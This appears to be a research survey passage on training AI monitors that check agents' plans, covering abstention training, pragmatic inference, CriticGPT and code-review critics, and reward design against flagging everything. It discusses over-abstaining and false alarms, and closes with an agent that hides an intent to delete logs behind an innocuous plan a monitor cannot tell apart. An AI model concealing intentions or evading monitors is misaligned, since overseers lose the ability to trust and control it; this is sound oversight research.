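Labelling is difficult because, before calling a plan sound, labellers must check that it leaves out nothing harmful. If they fail to notice that a plan leaves out a deletion of the logs, the operator may lower the threshold so that the monitor accepts the plan. The monitor will then be more likely to miss the same omission in use.

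## Training models to infer more or to object more

Training might improve a monitor's scores, which moving its threshold can't do. No published study appears to have trained a language model to read plans or lists literally, or to answer "unknown" about unlisted items. Belardinelli and colleagues set aside part of ClosureBench for training future models but tested only existing ones. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions using retrieved documents.

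### Learning to say "insufficient information"

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer a question when the documents support an answer and otherwise to reply "Insufficient information." In their example, a notice confirming a move supports an answer only if it names the new room.

They prepared three sets of documents for each question: the supporting evidence, the same evidence with distracting documents added, and the distracting documents alone. Training minimised

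loss = ℓ(answer | evidence) + ℓ(answer | evidence and distractors) + 0.5 × ℓ("insufficient" | distractors),

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target reply. Removing or changing terms shows what each one does.

| Method | Correct answers when the evidence is there | Answers given when it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 30.1% | 33.2% |
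| Training on answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Training on "insufficient" only | 0% | 0% |
| Training on both, distractors from other questions | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Training on both, matched distractors | 66.1% | 0% |

Training on one kind of reply made the model give that reply every time. When the distractors came from other questions, the model could often identify off-topic documents, though it still answered two-thirds of the questions whose documents were on topic but lacked the answer.

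The perfect score in the last row is for documents with none of the supporting evidence. When only one supporting document remained, the trained model still answered 83.1% of the time. A migration plan is more like this harder case, since its three steps concern the old server but don't determine what happens to the logs. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Its trained model answered only 9.5% of unanswerable questions from outside its training data, but it had trouble with documents that mentioned the right people or places but lacked a connecting fact.

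Training a model to answer "unknown" can also make it abstain too often. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that abstaining earns a reward directly, while answering earns one only if the model accepts the evidence and also gets the answer right. The paper proposes adding examples that mix sufficient evidence with irrelevant material. For a plan monitor, these would be complete plans that are long or untidy. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that a model trained on unanswerable problems labelled only "I don't know" may learn a similar shortcut and give that reply to everything.

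### Training on explanations of implied meaning

The most direct attempt to train pragmatic inference instead encourages enrichment. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 66,200 items, each with a question, an indirect reply and the "yes" or "no" that the reply implies. Each item also has two short explanations, called thoughts, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o mini wrote the correct thoughts, which support the right label. A linguist wrote 50 templates for the incorrect ones, based on the misunderstandings that arise when a speaker flouts one of Grice's maxims. If someone answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?", the correct thought is that the answer is obviously yes, and the incorrect one could be that the reply is irrelevant.

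The researchers trained three small models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the correct response, and direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the correct response relative to the incorrect one. They ran each method with and without the thoughts. The table gives average F1 scores, here calculated over both "yes" and "no".

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning: labels / with thoughts | Preferences: labels / with thoughts |
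| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 / 82.3 | 67.9 / 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 / 78.4 | 80.8 / 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 / 93.3 | 88.5 / 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report an average gain of about 11 points from adding thoughts. More than half of that gain comes from fine-tuning Llama, which training on labels alone had made worse. Even so, in the best result, a model with only 2 billion parameters matched a Llama 3.1 70B that had not had this training, at 93.1.

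The training also carried over to tasks that the models hadn't practised. After fine-tuning with explanations, called thoughts, Gemma's score on presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) rose from 17.4 to 44.3, and its score on reference (what a word such as "here" refers to) rose from 15.8 to 69.3. The explanations mattered, because fine-tuning on labels alone left the presupposition score almost unchanged and lowered the reference score to 4.3.

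So training can strengthen the tendency to infer more than the words state. The study can't show whether training could weaken it without loss, because every item has an implied answer and none accepts "the reply doesn't settle this". The researchers also trained models on the incorrect thoughts, and some of the fine-tuned models' scores fell to about 2%, far below chance. These models had probably learned to give wrong or unusable answers, whereas a literal reader would have withheld an answer.

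The transfer to other tasks suggests a risk in training models to read more literally. A monitor trained to infer less from plans might also infer less from its operator's instructions, which it still has to read cooperatively.

### Literal readings as a side effect

That spillover doesn't seem inevitable. Over the course of its training, OLMo-3 came to read "some" more literally but got better at understanding indirect answers to questions. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured how often models take "some" to mean "not all" at successive stages of training. OLMo-3's rate fell from 75.6% before any training on reasoning to 39.7% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and to 32.1% by the end. Over the same stages, its accuracy on indirect answers rose from 67.0% to 74.7%.

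Nobody designed the training to have this effect, and other training recipes gave different results. In Tülu-3, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference training. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. These results compare saved versions of models, so they don't establish which part of the training was responsible. They also concern single words, and a model that reads "some" literally may still treat a list of steps as complete.

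Having models reason before answering had a similar effect without further training. It reduced enriched readings of "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models. In Qwen3-8B, full reasoning lowered enriched readings of "some" by 28 points, but stopping the reasoning after 128 tokens raised them by 37. An operator who cuts a monitor's reasoning short to save money could therefore make it infer more.

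### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

A critic is a model trained to find faults in another model's work. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, is an early example built on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the faulty code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well with it.

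CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Contractors preferred its critiques of these bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The evidence on naturally occurring bugs is less clear. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same figure for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

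Both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false claims, so the researchers added a search procedure to control the balance. It generates 28 critiques of each answer and keeps the one with the highest

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

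Raising *k* selects longer critiques. This moves the operating point without retraining, and the researchers said they didn't know which balance was best.

CriticGPT without the search procedure caught more naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were correct, so its training did more than change how readily the model objected. This improvement depended on the inserted bugs. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse, perhaps because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to check them against.

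Both main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they can't be used to measure how often CriticGPT raises false alarms on sound work. The closest figure comes from ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, people who read its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without a critique, a second reviewer rated only 6% of such answers similarly poorly. CriticGPT had found real faults, but most of its reports didn't lead to a serious one.

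### Reviewers since CriticGPT

False alarms remained a problem for AI code reviewers. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that they overwhelmed developers with invalid warnings, and called for training specifically for critique. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23–29% of the known issues, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own system raised the share of matching comments to 25–38%, partly by finding fewer of the known issues (12–20%).

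Researchers now report both kinds of error more often. *CR-Bench* (2026) measures the ratio of a reviewer's useful comments to its useless ones, which exposes systems that find bugs by making a large number of comments. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a false positive rate with every detection figure.

In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that decides which of an AI reviewer's comments to keep. The training compares each piece of faulty code with a repaired version. If a comment reports a missing check, the filter should score it lower once the code includes the check, but an unrelated edit should not change the score.

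| Method | Share of real issues kept | False positives per code change | False positives when at least 70% of real issues are kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 reviewer alone | 58% | 2.14 | 3.18 |
| With a second model checking the comments | 55% | 1.92 | 2.73 |
| With the trained filter | 57% | 1.65 | 2.69 |

The filter removed nearly a quarter of the false positives and kept almost as many real issues. A plan monitor needs this kind of improvement, but the last column shows almost no advantage over the second model, which had no special training. On another set of code changes, the filter kept 84% of the relevant comments instead of 60%, but false positives rose from 0.34 to 0.42 per change.

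The evidence for training on pairs is also mixed. A version of the filter that learned only from separately labelled comments ranked faulty code above its repaired counterpart 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the full version did so 84% of the time. But in another of the paper's comparisons, a simple classifier scored 85% and the filter 88%. The paper is a preprint under review, and its figure for the full system varies between 77% and 89%.

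A filter can't catch a fault that the first reviewer missed. In reviews of plans, it could discard needless complaints about a second backup, but it couldn't add a missing complaint about the logs.

### What the reward pays for

These results make more sense once the reward is written down. Suppose a monitor in training earns 1 for flagging a faulty plan and loses *c* for flagging a sound one. If a plan has probability *p* of being faulty, flagging it earns on average

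*p* − *c* × (1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). If false alarms cost nothing, flagging every plan is the best policy, and the monitor has no reason to read them.

Penalizing false alarms isn't enough to prevent excessive flagging if most of the training plans are faulty. With *c* at 1 and 80% of the plans faulty, a monitor that flags everything still receives an average reward of 0.6 per plan. Safiron's detection rate rose when its developers switched to that proportion of faulty plans, but some of the rise may be due to a lower threshold for flagging.

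Matched pairs remove the incentive to flag everything if the monitor is rewarded only when it both flags the faulty plan and passes the matching sound one. Scoring answers separately can hide the same failure. On ClosureBench, one fixed baseline got 90% of single answers right but failed every group in which the answer depends on what the prompt declares complete.

An equal mix of unrelated sound and faulty plans would also stop the monitor from gaining by flagging everything. Pairs have the further advantage of removing shortcuts. If most faulty plans in the training set involve databases and most sound ones involve calendars, a monitor can do well by flagging databases. It can't do that when each faulty database plan is paired with a closely matched sound one. Li and colleagues' model failed in a similar way when its distractors came from other questions.

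One of the losses in CIVER makes the comparison explicit:

loss = max(0, *m* + score of the repaired version − score of the faulty version)

Suppose *m* is 1 and the monitor gives the faulty plan a suspicion score of 2.0 and its twin 1.8. The loss is 0.8. If the monitor becomes more suspicious of everything and gives 7.0 and 6.8, the loss is still 0.8. It reaches zero only when the faulty plan scores at least 1 higher than its twin. Because the loss doesn't depend on the overall level of suspicion, it can't set the alarm threshold. The operator still has to choose the threshold using sound plans.

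### Which pairs a plan monitor would need

An obvious pair of training examples is a migration plan that includes a backup and a copy without that step. If the training data marked every deleted step as a fault, the monitor would learn to object to every gap. The data would also need copies that omit something harmless, such as a progress message, and are labelled "sound". Someone has to decide which omissions are harmless, as Fox and colleagues did when they graded clinical facts.

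Pairs like those in CROWN-QA could instead teach the monitor to notice whether a list is presented as complete. Researchers could train the monitor on some of the benchmark's pairs and test it on lists from other fields.

Training on either kind of pair would not help a monitor detect an agent that hides its intention to delete the logs. That agent can write the same three steps as one that will keep them, and no training can make a monitor give different scores to identical inputs. The monitor would have to see something that differs between the two agents, such as their permissions or what each did after its last migration.
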